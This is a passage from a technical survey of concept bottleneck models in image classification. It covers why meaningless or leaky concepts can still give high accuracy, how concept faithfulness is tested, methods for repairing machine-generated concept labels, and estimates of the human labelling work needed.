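The final classifier was almost perfect on the drawn shapes of Elements whether the extractor had learned the right concepts or the wrong ones. This can happen on real photographs too, because the final classifier can learn from any values that separate the classes, even if they don't match their concept names. For example, LaBo's phrase selection raised accuracy when images were scarce, even though CLIP matched the chosen phrases to images less well.

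### Two linear layers make one

In label-free CBM and many later designs, the extractor is a matrix $W_c$ and the final classifier is a matrix $W_f$, so the class scores for an image with features $f(x)$ are $W_f W_c f(x)$. An ordinary linear classifier with weights $W = W_f W_c$ would compute the same scores.

Suppose a backbone produces two features, and an ordinary classifier uses the first as its goldfinch score and the second as its warbler score. A photograph with features (3, 1) is a goldfinch. Now insert two concepts named "yeoxs" and "hkeeyhw", whose values are $2f_1 + f_2$ and $f_1 + f_2$. The photograph's concept values are 7 and 4. The final classifier can undo the mixing:

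$$\underbrace{\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ -1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}}_{W_f} \underbrace{\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}}_{W_c} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The class scores are 7 − 4 = 3 and −7 + 8 = 1, the same as before. Two other concepts, with values $f_1 + f_2 = 4$ and $f_1 + 2f_2 = 5$, would give the same scores if the final classifier had rows (2, −1) and (−1, 1). Any two different mixtures of the features can produce these scores, whatever the concepts are called.

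Tapli and colleagues tried this on ImageNet100 with the random strings and Roman-law terms from their entropy test. Their linear CBMs were over 85% accurate with either list, compared with 91.3% for a linear classifier on the same features. One explanation based on Roman law lists "jurisprudentes", "fifth", "record", "links" and "handle". The ResNet-50 backbone produces 2,048 features and the random list had 2,500 strings, so the concept layer was in principle wide enough to pass on every feature, though a shorter list would lose some.

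A linear CBM collapses in the same way whether its concepts are wrong or perfectly faithful. Because of this collapse, we can't tell from its accuracy which they are.

As a remedy, Tapli and colleagues build the extractor from two layers with a ReLU between them, which sets negative numbers to zero, so the extractor and the final classifier no longer multiply into one matrix. With this change, replacing the list of relevant concepts with random strings lowered accuracy by roughly 25 points, to around 60%, which is still far above the 1% expected from guessing among 100 classes. The ReLU also lowered accuracy with relevant concepts, from 88.0% to 82.3%. Training the final classifier to imitate an ordinary linear classifier recovered about three points.

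The extra layer makes accuracy depend on the concept list, but doesn't ensure that the concepts are right. If someone swapped the "four wheels" and "whiskers" scores on every training image, the non-linear model would classify just as well, but every explanation that mentioned either concept would be wrong. Tapli and colleagues say that their final models still need checking for leakage.

### Random directions preserve the features

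A related argument covers extractors that have learned nothing at all. Let $a$ be an image's features and let each row of $P$ be a random direction, so that the concept values are $c = Pa$. Schmalwasser and colleagues assume that the features of all images lie in a flat subspace with only $m$ dimensions, even if each feature vector has thousands of entries. Then $a = Uz$, where the columns of $U$ span the subspace and $z$ has $m$ entries. If there are at least $m$ random concepts, $PU$ almost certainly loses nothing, and the final classifier can recover the features exactly:

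$$a = U(PU)^{\dagger} c, \qquad h(c) = \text{softmax}\big(W_g\, U (PU)^{\dagger} c\big).$$

The dagger marks the pseudoinverse, which undoes the multiplication by $PU$, and $W_g$ contains the weights of the original classifier. If a network's 2,048 features varied along only 50 independent directions, 50 random concepts would be enough to reproduce every prediction.

Real features don't lie exactly in a flat subspace, but there is evidence that they lie close to a curved surface with few dimensions. In that case, projecting them onto enough random directions provably keeps the distances between points approximately the same. The number of directions needed grows in proportion to the surface's dimension but only with the logarithm of the number of features. Undoing the projection may then require a non-linear final classifier, which most CBMs don't have. The theory therefore explains how meaningless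 concepts could support high accuracy, but experiments are needed to show whether they do.

On CIFAR-100, Schmalwasser and colleagues built CBMs with random directions in place of named concepts and trained only a sparse linear classifier on top. As they added more directions, accuracy rose towards that of a classifier without a bottleneck, and the error in reconstructing the original features fell. CBMs of the same size with named concepts from Broden, ConceptNet or a GPT model did only slightly better. The pattern was similar on CIFAR-10, CUB and Elements.

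Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, had already shown something like this with handwritten digits. The task was to tell whether a 0, 1, 6 or 7 is even. Each concept was a random plane dividing the space of pixel values, and an image counted as having the concept if it fell on one particular side. They trained one classifier on the correct present/absent labels and another on an extractor's graded predictions of those labels.

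| Random concepts | Accuracy with present/absent labels | Accuracy with graded predictions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.8% | 59.2% |
| 2 | 65.3% | 71.6% |
| 5 | 72.2% | 80.6% |
| 10 | 73.3% | 82.7% |
| 50 | 78.2% | 89.7% |
| 100 | 78.3% | 92.4% |

A network that read the pixels directly reached 99% accuracy. Rounding concept values to 0 or 1 discards a lot of information, but a model still identified most of the even digits from 100 rounded, meaningless concepts.

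### Leakage with correct labels

The gap between the last two columns is leakage. Suppose the extractor in a bird classifier gives "black wings" a value of about 0.91 for goldfinches and 0.95 for crows. Both values mean "present", so concept accuracy counts both as correct. But a final classifier with large enough weights can separate the two species with a threshold of 0.93, using a difference that has nothing to do with whether the wings are black.

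*Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (Moreau, Pineau Ferrand and colleagues, 2026) gives a real example from a classifier of news articles with photographs. Early in training, the classifier's value for "athletic performance" was highest for sports articles, as it should be. But the value also differed clearly between articles on food, music and technology, even though those topics don't differ in anything to do with athletes.

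Better labels don't necessarily prevent this. In another experiment, Mahinpei and colleagues trained an extractor on two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", using only images of other digits, so every label was "absent" and correct. The true concept values were useless for telling odd digits from even ones, so a classifier that used them should have been right half the time. With the extractor's values, it was right 69% of the time. The researchers trained the extractor first, without any information about odd and even, so the task couldn't have shaped its values. But the extractor's confidence in "absent" still varied slightly with the main way the images differed, which gave the classifier enough information to beat chance.

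This experiment disproved a suggestion made a month earlier by Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*. They had found leakage in jointly trained models and suggested that keeping the task out of the extractor's training would avoid it. Their test used the knee x-rays, which have human labels for ten concepts. They trained CBMs with a single concept each and compared them with a classifier that received the true value of that concept. Across the ten concepts, the typical error in the severity grade was 0.59 to 0.80 with the true value, but 0.44 to 0.50 with the jointly trained model's value. A joint model with all ten concepts had an error of 0.42, so the value learned for a single concept must have contained almost as much information about severity as all ten together.

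Missing concepts make leakage worse. Mahinpei and colleagues built a task whose answer depends on whether at least two of three numbers are positive, then gave a CBM labels for only two of the numbers. A model that knows only the true signs of those two can reach an AUC of 0.875. The jointly trained CBM reached 0.999, and each of its two concept values predicted the sign of the third number with an AUC of about 0.75. Adding an unlabelled value to the bottleneck didn't help, because that value didn't reliably represent the missing concept.

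The amount of leakage also depends on technical choices. On another synthetic dataset, task accuracy was 74.5% with the true concept labels, 95.9% with an extractor's raw outputs, and 89.5% when a sigmoid limited those outputs to between 0 and 1. The concepts and their labels were the same each time, so the differences in accuracy did not come from how well the concepts suited the task.

### Penalising everything except the concept

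Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, trace leakage to the training objective. The concept loss requires the value $z_j$ to contain enough information to predict concept $c_j$, but nothing prevents it from containing other information too. In the worst case, $z_j$ could encode the whole image and still satisfy the loss.

Their remedy adds the opposite requirement, that the concept label should be enough to predict the value. For concepts that are present or absent, this amounts to a penalty of the form

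$$\gamma \sum_j \big(z_j(x) - g(c_j)\big)^2, \qquad g(\text{present}) = 3, \quad g(\text{absent}) = -3.$$

All birds with black wings should now get the same value, whatever their species. Random noise added to the values during training hides small differences that remain. The parameter $\gamma$ sets the strength of the penalty.

Leakage is measured as how much the concept values reduce uncertainty about some known attributes withheld from training, beyond what the true concepts already reveal. The table compares a standard CBM with the model trained with the strongest penalty.

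| Dataset | Leakage, standard | Leakage, penalty | Task accuracy, standard | Task accuracy, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3d | 18.1% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 30.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 18.5% | 17.6% | 73.8% | 70.5% |
| CUB | 3.8% | 2.4% | 77.6% | 73.5% |
| AwA2 | 1.4% | 0.7% | 91.1% | 88.7% |

On Shapes3d, the task was to name the object's shape, and the concepts covered only its colour and size. Colour and size don't reveal the shape, yet the standard CBM always named it correctly. With the penalty, its task accuracy fell to nearly the 25% expected from guessing among four shapes. Concept accuracy was 100% in both cases, so perfect task and concept accuracy together don't rule out leakage.

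The penalty had little effect on CIFAR-10, the only one of these datasets whose concepts came from GPT-3. Almudévar and colleagues say that complete removal is difficult for highly varied images and may depend on the backbone. The penalty also pulls each value towards its label, so it preserves the flaws in machine-made labels that are wrong or that already reveal the class, as CB-LLM's corrected labels do.

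### The number of effective concepts

Srivastava and colleagues proved that the expected error of random concepts approaches zero as their number approaches the number of backbone features. They therefore compare CBMs at a fixed number of effective concepts (NEC), which is the average number of non-zero weights per class:

$$\text{NEC} = \frac{1}{C} \sum_{i=1}^{C} \sum_{j=1}^{K} \mathbf{1}[w_{ij} \neq 0].$$

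$C$ is the number of classes, $K$ is the number of concepts, and the indicator $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 for each nonzero weight $w_{ij}$. VLG-CBM's limit of five concepts per class is an NEC of 5.

The two-feature example shows why limiting the number of concepts each class can use makes random concepts less useful. "Yeoxs" and "hkeeyhw" each mix both features, so the final classifier needs both concepts for every class score, an NEC of 2. If each class could use only one concept, the classifier could no longer undo the mixing. Concepts that each followed a single feature would work just as well with an NEC of 1. This is consistent with what Schrodi and colleagues found when they tightened a similar limit on the number of active concepts per image, which reduced the accuracy of random concept vectors.

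NEC counts weights and does not measure what the values mean. Margeloiu and colleagues' x-ray models had only one concept, and that concept leaked nearly everything. A CBM whose only goldfinch concept is "goldfinch" would have an excellent NEC. So would one whose "black wings" value responds to goldfinches because a detector looked for black wings only in photographs of goldfinches. A low NEC makes explanations short and makes it harder to combine meaningless values into a good classifier, but it does not help when a few values contain the class.

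### Testing the concepts themselves

The easiest check is a random-vocabulary control, which retrains the same model with random strings as concept names. If accuracy falls sharply, it depends at least partly on the concept list, as with the non-linear models of Tapli and colleagues. If accuracy hardly changes, as with their linear models, it is no evidence that the concepts are right. The control tests the list as a whole, so it can't identify a wrong concept in a good list.

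When people know the rule that connects concepts to answers, they can use it in place of the learned final classifier. A high score then shows that the concept values contain the right information in the form the rule expects. On Elements, this test revealed a problem with the extractor trained on dissimilar images, which reached only 21% accuracy with the true rule. Most datasets have no such rule, though a medical checklist that turns signs into a diagnosis might work as one.

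A fixed rule can't exploit leakage, so this test separates leakage from incorrect concepts. Schmalwasser and colleagues applied a published leakage measure to their Elements models. The model whose extractor made no concept errors had the highest score, 0.56, because its learned classifier still used extra information in the concept values. The model with badly wrong concepts scored 0.41. The amount of leakage therefore doesn't indicate whether a model's concepts are correct.

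#### Interventions

Replacing predicted concept values with true ones should improve a model's answers if the final classifier uses the values as their names suggest. But Almudévar and colleagues found that, even with human labels, correcting many of a standard concept bottleneck model's concepts could increase its error, because the corrections removed leaked information that the classifier relied on.

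Moreau and colleagues ran the test on models trained with machine-made labels for their news data, which has four topics and 195 concepts. Besides two familiar designs, they tested CT-CBM, which keeps only a subset of concepts that it can detect reliably, and their own f-CBM, which penalises leakage. They measure the leakage of concept $i$ as

$$\frac{1}{H(y)}\,\max\big\{I(v_i; y) - I(\ell_i; y),\; 0\big\}.$$

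$I(v_i; y)$ is the information that the model's value $v_i$ gives about the topic $y$, $I(\ell_i; y)$ is the information that the label $\ell_i$ gives about the topic, and $H(y)$ is the total uncertainty about the topic. If identifying a topic takes 2 bits, and the label provides 0.5 bits and the model's value provides 1.1, leakage is $(1.1 - 0.5)/2 = 0.3$.

| Model | Task accuracy | Leakage | Effect of correcting concepts |
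|---|---|---|---|
| Independent CBM | 97.3% | 0.027 | improves, then slips slightly |
| Label-free CBM | 98.1% | 0.388 | almost none |
| CT-CBM | 98.3% | 0.377 | gets worse |
| f-CBM | 97.7% | 0.005 | improves steadily |

The four models differ by one point in accuracy and by a factor of almost 80 in leakage, and corrections help some of them and harm another.

These "true" values also come from models, as the sum of CLIP's score for the photograph and a sentence encoder's score for the text. Passing the test therefore shows that f-CBM's final classifier uses its values as the labelling models would, not that either matches a person's judgement. The leakage measure has the same limitation, because it subtracts any information about the topic that the labels already contain. Label-free CBM's result may also reflect a mismatch in scale, since its training loss ignores the size of the values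 and the corrections were on the labels' scale.

Interventions also reveal little about the extractor. Once someone has replaced every concept value, the extractor no longer affects the answer, so the intervention tests only the final classifier. Interventions don't show that a concept causes the answer in the real world either. Koh and colleagues point out that correcting a concept can improve accuracy just because the concept is a good predictor.

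#### Location in the image

A model's prediction of wing pattern should depend on the wing. Margeloiu and colleagues checked this with saliency maps, which estimate how much each pixel influences a prediction. In their CUB examples, the prediction for "wing pattern" depended on the entire bird, and none of three saliency methods highlighted the leg for "leg colour". This was true of both jointly and independently trained models, even though the models had predicted the concept correctly in these photographs.

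CUB's species-wide labels probably contribute to this, because an extractor can match them by recognising the species from any part of the bird. But the saliency maps are also imperfect, and the researchers suspect that existing methods may not suit CBMs. A more direct test is to erase the part and measure how the concept's value changes, as Schrodi and colleagues did with a chainsaw's blade. A good result on either test shows that the extractor uses the right place, but it could still be responding to the wing's shape instead of its pattern.

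#### Studies with people

People can judge whether a concept's values match its name, and whether the explanations help them do a task. To judge the match, they should see images from the whole range of values, without knowing the model's answer. Most studies, including the one on label-free CBM, have used only the images with the highest values, which are the easiest cases.

The second question needs a task with a measurable result. The practitioners who removed suspicious concepts from post-hoc CBMs raised accuracy on the affected class by about ten points, which shows that the names gave useful information about the models' mistakes. Whether people would notice wrong names is still untested by this result. A study could test it by giving participants two equally accurate models, one with its concept names shuffled, and asking which explanations to trust.

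## Repairing machine-made labels with a little human labelling

Human labels collected to test a model's concepts can also improve those concepts. Other repairs need no human labels and rely on the labelling model's confidence, a different loss or the way concepts occur together. The main difficulty is correcting consistent errors, such as marking "boat" wherever there is water, because these don't cancel out as the dataset grows.

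### Spreading human labels to similar images

In *Concepts Worth Having*, Debole and colleagues propose VH-CBM, in which experts label the concepts in a few images and a Gaussian process extends these labels to the rest. The method uses a VLM's image features but ignores its concept labels, so it also works with DINOv3, which was trained without text.

A Gaussian process estimates an unknown value from known values nearby and attaches an uncertainty to each estimate. The kernel defines "nearby". For images with feature vectors $z$ and $z'$, VH-CBM uses

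$$K(z, z') = \alpha^2 \exp\left(-\frac{\|z - z'\|^2}{2\rho^2}\right),$$

where $\alpha$ sets the size of the values and the length scale $\rho$ sets how far a label's influence reaches. Training adjusts both.

For example, the simplest kind of Gaussian process might have $\alpha = 1$, $2\rho^2 = 4$ and one labelled image, which has black wings and so gets the value 1. For a new image at distance 1, the kernel is $e^{-0.25} = 0.78$, so the estimate is 0.78, with a variance of $1 - 0.78^2 = 0.39$. At distance 4, the kernel is only 0.02, so the estimate and variance are close to 0 and 1, their values with no labelled images.

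VH-CBM fits a Gaussian process for each concept. If a concept has several mutually exclusive values, such as colours, a softmax makes their probabilities sum to one, so a high probability for "red" means a lower one for "blue". VH-CBM then trains a final linear classifier on the estimated concepts of all training images, which need only class labels.

Debole and colleagues started with 40 labelled images and added 60 images' worth of labels in each of five rounds, for a total of 340. The table shows concept F1, averaged over present and absent labels. Marking every concept absent would score between 0.4 and 0.5.

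| Dataset | Share of training set labelled | Best VLM-only method | Standard CBM, same number of labels | VH-CBM with CLIP | VH-CBM with DINOv3 | Standard CBM, all labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3d | 0.7% | 0.57 | 0.77 | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| CelebA | 1.4% | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.77 |
| Derma (skin lesions) | 4.8% | 0.42 | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| CUB | 7.0% | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.86 |

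VH-CBM beats the VLM-only methods on every dataset, and by a wide margin on Shapes3d and Derma. VLG-CBM's 0.79 on CUB may be too high, because its detector probably received the species along with each image.

VH-CBM's score on CUB also needs careful interpretation. All birds of a species share the same concept labels, so a model can score well by recognising the species, and DINOv3's features may be particularly good for this.

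The standard CBM has a weaker backbone than VH-CBM, so its lower scores don't show that VH-CBM's Gaussian process helps. A linear probe on the same features is a fairer comparison. With DINOv3's features, the probe matched or beat VH-CBM on CelebA and Derma. When both methods learned from 340 randomly chosen images, VH-CBM was ahead in only four of eight comparisons. Most of the improvement in concept F1 therefore seems to come from human labels and good features.

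The Gaussian process has a clearer advantage in calibration. With CLIP's features, the probe's calibration error was 0.28 on CelebA and 0.23 on CUB, compared with 0.04 and 0.02 for VH-CBM. On Shapes3d, both errors were close to zero.

### Choosing what to label

Well-calibrated uncertainty estimates could save work by showing which concepts to label. In each round on CelebA, VH-CBM draws 95 random images, which have 3,705 concept values in total, and selects the 2,340 most uncertain values for labelling. Labelling every concept in 60 images would take the same number of labels.

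Choosing by uncertainty rather than at random made little difference at 340 images. With CLIP's features, it raised concept F1 by 0.01 to 0.03. With DINOv3's features, random choice matched or beat it on all four datasets, by up to 0.04. Spreading the questions over 95 images may also take annotators longer, because they have to look at more images.

*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025) reports that asking about the most uncertain concepts reduces the number of labels needed, but only if the uncertainty estimates are informative. *Learning Perceptual Concepts by Bootstrapping from Human Queries* (2021) found that actively choosing queries helped more when positive examples were harder to find. A concept can be uncertain but irrelevant to the answer, so one selection rule in *Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks* (2025) favours concepts that are uncertain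 and influential.

Picking the images the model is least certain about for human labelling is a poor way to find consistent errors. A model that has learned to recognise boats by water will be confident that a photograph of an empty lake shows a boat, so this method won't select the photograph, even though labelling it would reveal the mistake. Some of the images people label should therefore always be chosen at random.

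### Filtering labels by confidence

Li and Huai (2026), in *Uncertainty-aware Language Guidance for Concept Bottleneck Models*, filter Grounding DINO's labels without human input. As in VLG-CBM, the detector looks only for concepts that a language model listed for the image's true class. They keep a label if its confidence is at least $1 - \lambda$, and they set $\lambda$ using conformal risk control, a statistical method for setting thresholds.

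The choice depends on three losses. Here $C$ is the set of concepts kept for image $x$ of class $y$, and $S_y$ is the full list for that class.

- **Discriminability** compares how well the kept concepts and the other classes' concepts fit the image. With $\text{Sim}$ equal to one plus CLIP's cosine similarity, the loss is

$$1 - \frac{\sum_{s \in C} \text{Sim}(x, s)}{\sum_{y' \ne y} \sum_{s \in S_{y'}} \text{Sim}(x, s)}.$$

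- **Coverage** is the average distance, between text vectors, from each concept in $S_y$ to the nearest kept concept.
- **Diversity** is one minus the summed distances between pairs of kept concepts, divided by the same sum for all of $S_y$.

Li and Huai set aside 20% of the training images as a calibration set and compute each loss on them. If $\hat R(\lambda)$ is the average loss on $N$ calibration images and $\alpha$ the highest acceptable value, they take the smallest $\lambda$ for which

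$$\hat R(\lambda) \le \alpha - \frac{1 - \alpha}{N}.$$

They do this for all three losses and use the largest of the three $\lambda$ values. If the targets are achievable, the expected value of each loss on a new image is at most its $\alpha$. This bound requires the calibration images and the new image to be exchangeable, which holds if they are random draws from the same collection but may not hold for images from another hospital.

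The guarantee doesn't limit the number of wrong labels. All three losses fall as the filter keeps more concepts, whether or not those concepts are in the image. Suppose the goldfinch list has ten concepts and a photograph shows six. Keeping all ten gives the best possible coverage and diversity, although four labels are wrong. The procedure can't detect these errors because the calibration images have no human concept labels.

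The reported discriminability loss is also hard to reconcile with the formula. With ten classes and equally long lists, keeping every concept should still give a loss of about $1 - 1/9 = 0.89$, because the denominator covers nine lists. Li and Huai report 0.68 on CIFAR-10, so they may have calculated the loss differently.

They also paste image patches showing rare concepts into other training images. Their full method reached 75.5% accuracy on CUB, compared with 74.4% for VLG-CBM, but they don't compare the filtered labels with human ones. The filter may not remove many errors, since Grounding DINO's confidence did little to separate right labels from wrong ones on CUB.

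The same procedure could limit wrong labels if people labelled the calibration images. The loss could be the share of absent concepts that the filter marks as present. With 200 labelled images and a target of 5%, the measured share would have to be at most $0.05 - 0.95/200$, or about 4.5%.

### Changing the concept loss

Penaloza, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Concept Mislabeling in Concept Bottleneck Models Through Preference Optimization*, leave the labels alone and change how the model learns from them. They adapt a method for training language models on pairs of better and worse answers. Here the dataset's concept labels, $c$, play the better answer, and a random sample from the model's own predictions, $c'$, plays the worse one. The loss is

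$$L_{\text{CPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\log \frac{\pi_\theta(c \mid x)}{\pi_0(c \mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi_\theta(c' \mid x)}{\pi_0(c' \mid x)}\right)\right],$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the extractor's predicted distribution, $\pi_0$ a prior and $\sigma$ the sigmoid function. The loss assumes only that the dataset's labels are better than the model's guesses, not that they are correct.

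With a uniform prior and a single concept, the loss is constant when the sample agrees with the label, so the model learns nothing from that example. When they disagree, the loss is the usual cross-entropy. On average, this multiplies the cross-entropy gradient by $1 - p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives the dataset's label. The gradient shrinks from 0.1 to 0.01 when $p$ is 0.9, but only from 0.9 to 0.81 when $p$ is 0.1.

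Penaloza and colleagues prove that label errors shift this gradient less than they shift the cross-entropy gradient. The proof relies on the new gradient being smaller, but halving the cross-entropy loss would also shrink its gradient, so the theorem is a weak explanation for why the method works.

The gradient formula shows how the new loss changes the predictions. Suppose that 80% of a group of similar images have the label "present". With cross-entropy, the predicted probability $p$ settles at 0.8. With the new loss, it settles where $0.8(1-p)^2 = 0.2p^2$, so $p = 0.67$. The model becomes less confident but still follows the majority. If most photographs of water have the label "boat", it will still predict boats in them.

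The table shows CUB results for jointly trained CBMs. In the second row, the researchers flipped labels more often where the original annotators were less confident. In the other rows, they altered labels within groups of related concepts, for example changing red wings to brown.

| Errors added | Task accuracy, cross-entropy | Task accuracy, new loss | Concept AUC, cross-entropy | Concept AUC, new loss |
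|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.3% | 80.0% | 0.937 | 0.952 |
| By annotator confidence | 73.3% | 79.3% | 0.876 | 0.913 |
| 10% of groups | 74.1% | 79.6% | 0.914 | 0.941 |
| 20% of groups | 71.9% | 79.3% | 0.851 | 0.893 |
| 40% of groups | 68.2% | 78.0% | 0.652 | 0.695 |

The new loss helps in every row, including the first, which has no added errors, so part of its benefit is unrelated to them. On CelebA without added errors, it raised task accuracy but lowered concept AUC from 0.873 to 0.857. With 40% of the groups altered, task accuracy on CUB is still 78% even though the concepts have become unreliable, so the joint model must be getting much of its information about the species from something other than correct concepts.

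Penaloza and colleagues added all these errors at random and didn't test labels made by a VLM. The loss adds only about 5% to training time, but there is no evidence yet that it corrects the mistakes of CLIP or a detector.

### Learning which concepts occur together

Park (2026), in *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models*, uses the fact that concepts are related. An ordinary CBM predicts each concept separately, so correcting "black wings" doesn't change "cone-shaped beak". Park's model instead learns $K$ typical combinations of concepts, called latent classes, and mixes them:

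$$p(c \mid x) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \pi_k(x) \prod_j p_{kj}(x)^{c_j}\,(1 - p_{kj}(x))^{1 - c_j}.$$

Here $\pi_k(x)$ is the probability that image $x$ belongs to latent class $k$, and $p_{kj}(x)$ is the probability of concept $j$ within that class. When a user supplies a concept's value, the model multiplies each $\pi_k$ by the probability of that value in class $k$ and rescales the results so they add up to 1.

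Suppose the model gives a bird a 30% chance of belonging to a goldfinch-like class and a 70% chance of belonging to a warbler-like class. Black wings and a cone-shaped beak each have a probability of 0.9 in the goldfinch-like class and 0.1 in the warbler-like class. The probability of a cone-shaped beak is then 0.34. If the user confirms black wings, the probability of the goldfinch-like class rises to $0.27/(0.27 + 0.07) = 79\%$, and the probability of a cone-shaped beak rises to 0.74.

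On CUB, correcting the five most uncertain concepts raised task accuracy to 96.9%, compared with 76.8% for a CBM that treats concepts as independent. CUB gives every bird of a species the same concept labels, which favours this method because a few correct answers almost determine the rest. On CIFAR-10, accuracy averaged over all numbers of corrections was 84.5%, compared with 81.9% for the same baseline.

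The model can also allow for mistakes by the user. If answers are wrong with probability 0.2, confirming black wings raises the probability of the goldfinch-like class only to 55%. In a simulation on CUB with this error rate, average accuracy was 93.7% when the model allowed for mistakes and 82.3% when it didn't. The calculation assumes a known error rate and independent mistakes, so it doesn't fit someone who always confuses the same two colours.

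Missing training labels drop out of the product. Accuracy was 72.4% with all of CUB's labels, 70.8% with half of them removed, and 65.6% with 70% removed.

Park also tested labels made by CLIP, randomly keeping between 3% and 30% of them. The models read features from a frozen CLIP encoder. The AUC columns show how well the models predicted the remaining concepts after 20 were revealed.

| CLIP labels kept | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 AUC | CIFAR-10 AUC, independent concepts | CIFAR-100 accuracy | CIFAR-100 accuracy, label-free CBM |
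|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 87.7% | 0.961 | 0.945 | 65.5% | 64.8% |
| 30% | 87.5% | 0.956 | 0.941 | 64.2% | 63.9% |
| 10% | 87.8% | 0.944 | 0.935 | 60.9% | 63.4% |
| 3% | 87.9% | 0.933 | 0.920 | 59.2% | 62.3% |

Losing most of the labels did little harm on CIFAR-10 and more on CIFAR-100. The model with independent concepts was nearly as robust to the loss, so much of the robustness must come from CLIP's features, which probably make CLIP's own labels easy to predict. Even 3% of the labels is still a lot to collect by hand, since CIFAR-10's 45,000 training images and 143 concepts would require about 193,000 labels. That is about 410 hours of human work at CUB's rate of 7.64 seconds per question.

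The "true" concepts in these tests also came from CLIP, so the results measure agreement with CLIP. If CLIP marks a boat wherever there is water, Park's model will learn to associate the two, and confirming "water" would then make the model more likely to predict a boat that isn't there.

### Which errors each method can correct

| Method | What it needs | What it assumes | What it can correct |
|---|---|---|---|
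| VH-CBM | Human labels for a few hundred images | Similar features mean similar concepts | Random and consistent machine errors, if the features show the concept |
| Conformal filtering | A calibration set with class labels | Exchangeable images; confidence reflects correctness | Wrong labels with low confidence |
| Preference optimization | Only the existing labels | Labels are better than the model's guesses | Some of the damage from random errors |
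| Latent Class CBM | Some concept labels; user corrections are optional | Concepts follow a limited number of patterns | Missing labels, and errors related to a user's correction |

Only VH-CBM uses independent information during training, so it can remove a consistent machine error. It can still introduce new errors, for example if every labelled boat is on water. For a dataset with no human labels, a sensible first step is to have people label a few hundred images and train a linear probe on them. A Gaussian process is worth adding if users will read the concept values as probabilities.

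### Estimating the work for a new dataset

Suppose a new dataset has 20,000 images and 30 concepts. Twenty-five of the concepts are each present in at least 20% of images, and the other five in only 2%. Labelling every image for every concept would take about 1,270 hours at 7.64 seconds per question.

Labelling 340 training images would take 22 hours. The figure of 340 comes from the VH-CBM experiments and may not suit other data, so it is better to label in batches and stop when concept accuracy on separate test images levels off.

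The test images need human labels too. If a model's recall for a concept is around 80%, estimating it to within 10 percentage points takes about 62 images that have the concept. Finding that many means labelling about 310 random images if the concept is present in 20% of images, or 3,100 if it is present in 2%.

Annotators can find training examples of rare concepts faster by checking images that a detector has labelled positive. Collecting 50 positive examples of a concept that appears in 2% of images takes about 2,500 questions if the images are chosen at random. If 30% of the detector's positive labels are right, checking those takes only about 167. This method misses any examples the detector didn't label positive, so it can't replace the random test images.

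| Task | Questions | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Training: 340 images, all concepts | 10,200 | 22 |
| Training: extra examples of five rare concepts | 835 | 2 |
| Testing: 310 images, all concepts | 9,300 | 20 |
| Testing: 2,790 more images for each of the five rare concepts | 13,950 | 30 |
| Second annotator for 100 test images | 3,000 | 6 |
| **Total** | **37,285** | **79** |

The total is about two weeks full time, or 6% of the work of labelling everything. More than a third of it goes into testing five rare concepts, so dropping those that don't matter for the task would save the most time. The extra questions leave most concepts in those images unlabelled, and training should treat the missing labels as unknown. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026) does this by recording 1 for present, 0 for absent and −1 for not labelled. It also draws the images for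 each concept from across the classes, which makes it harder for an extractor to learn the class instead of the concept.
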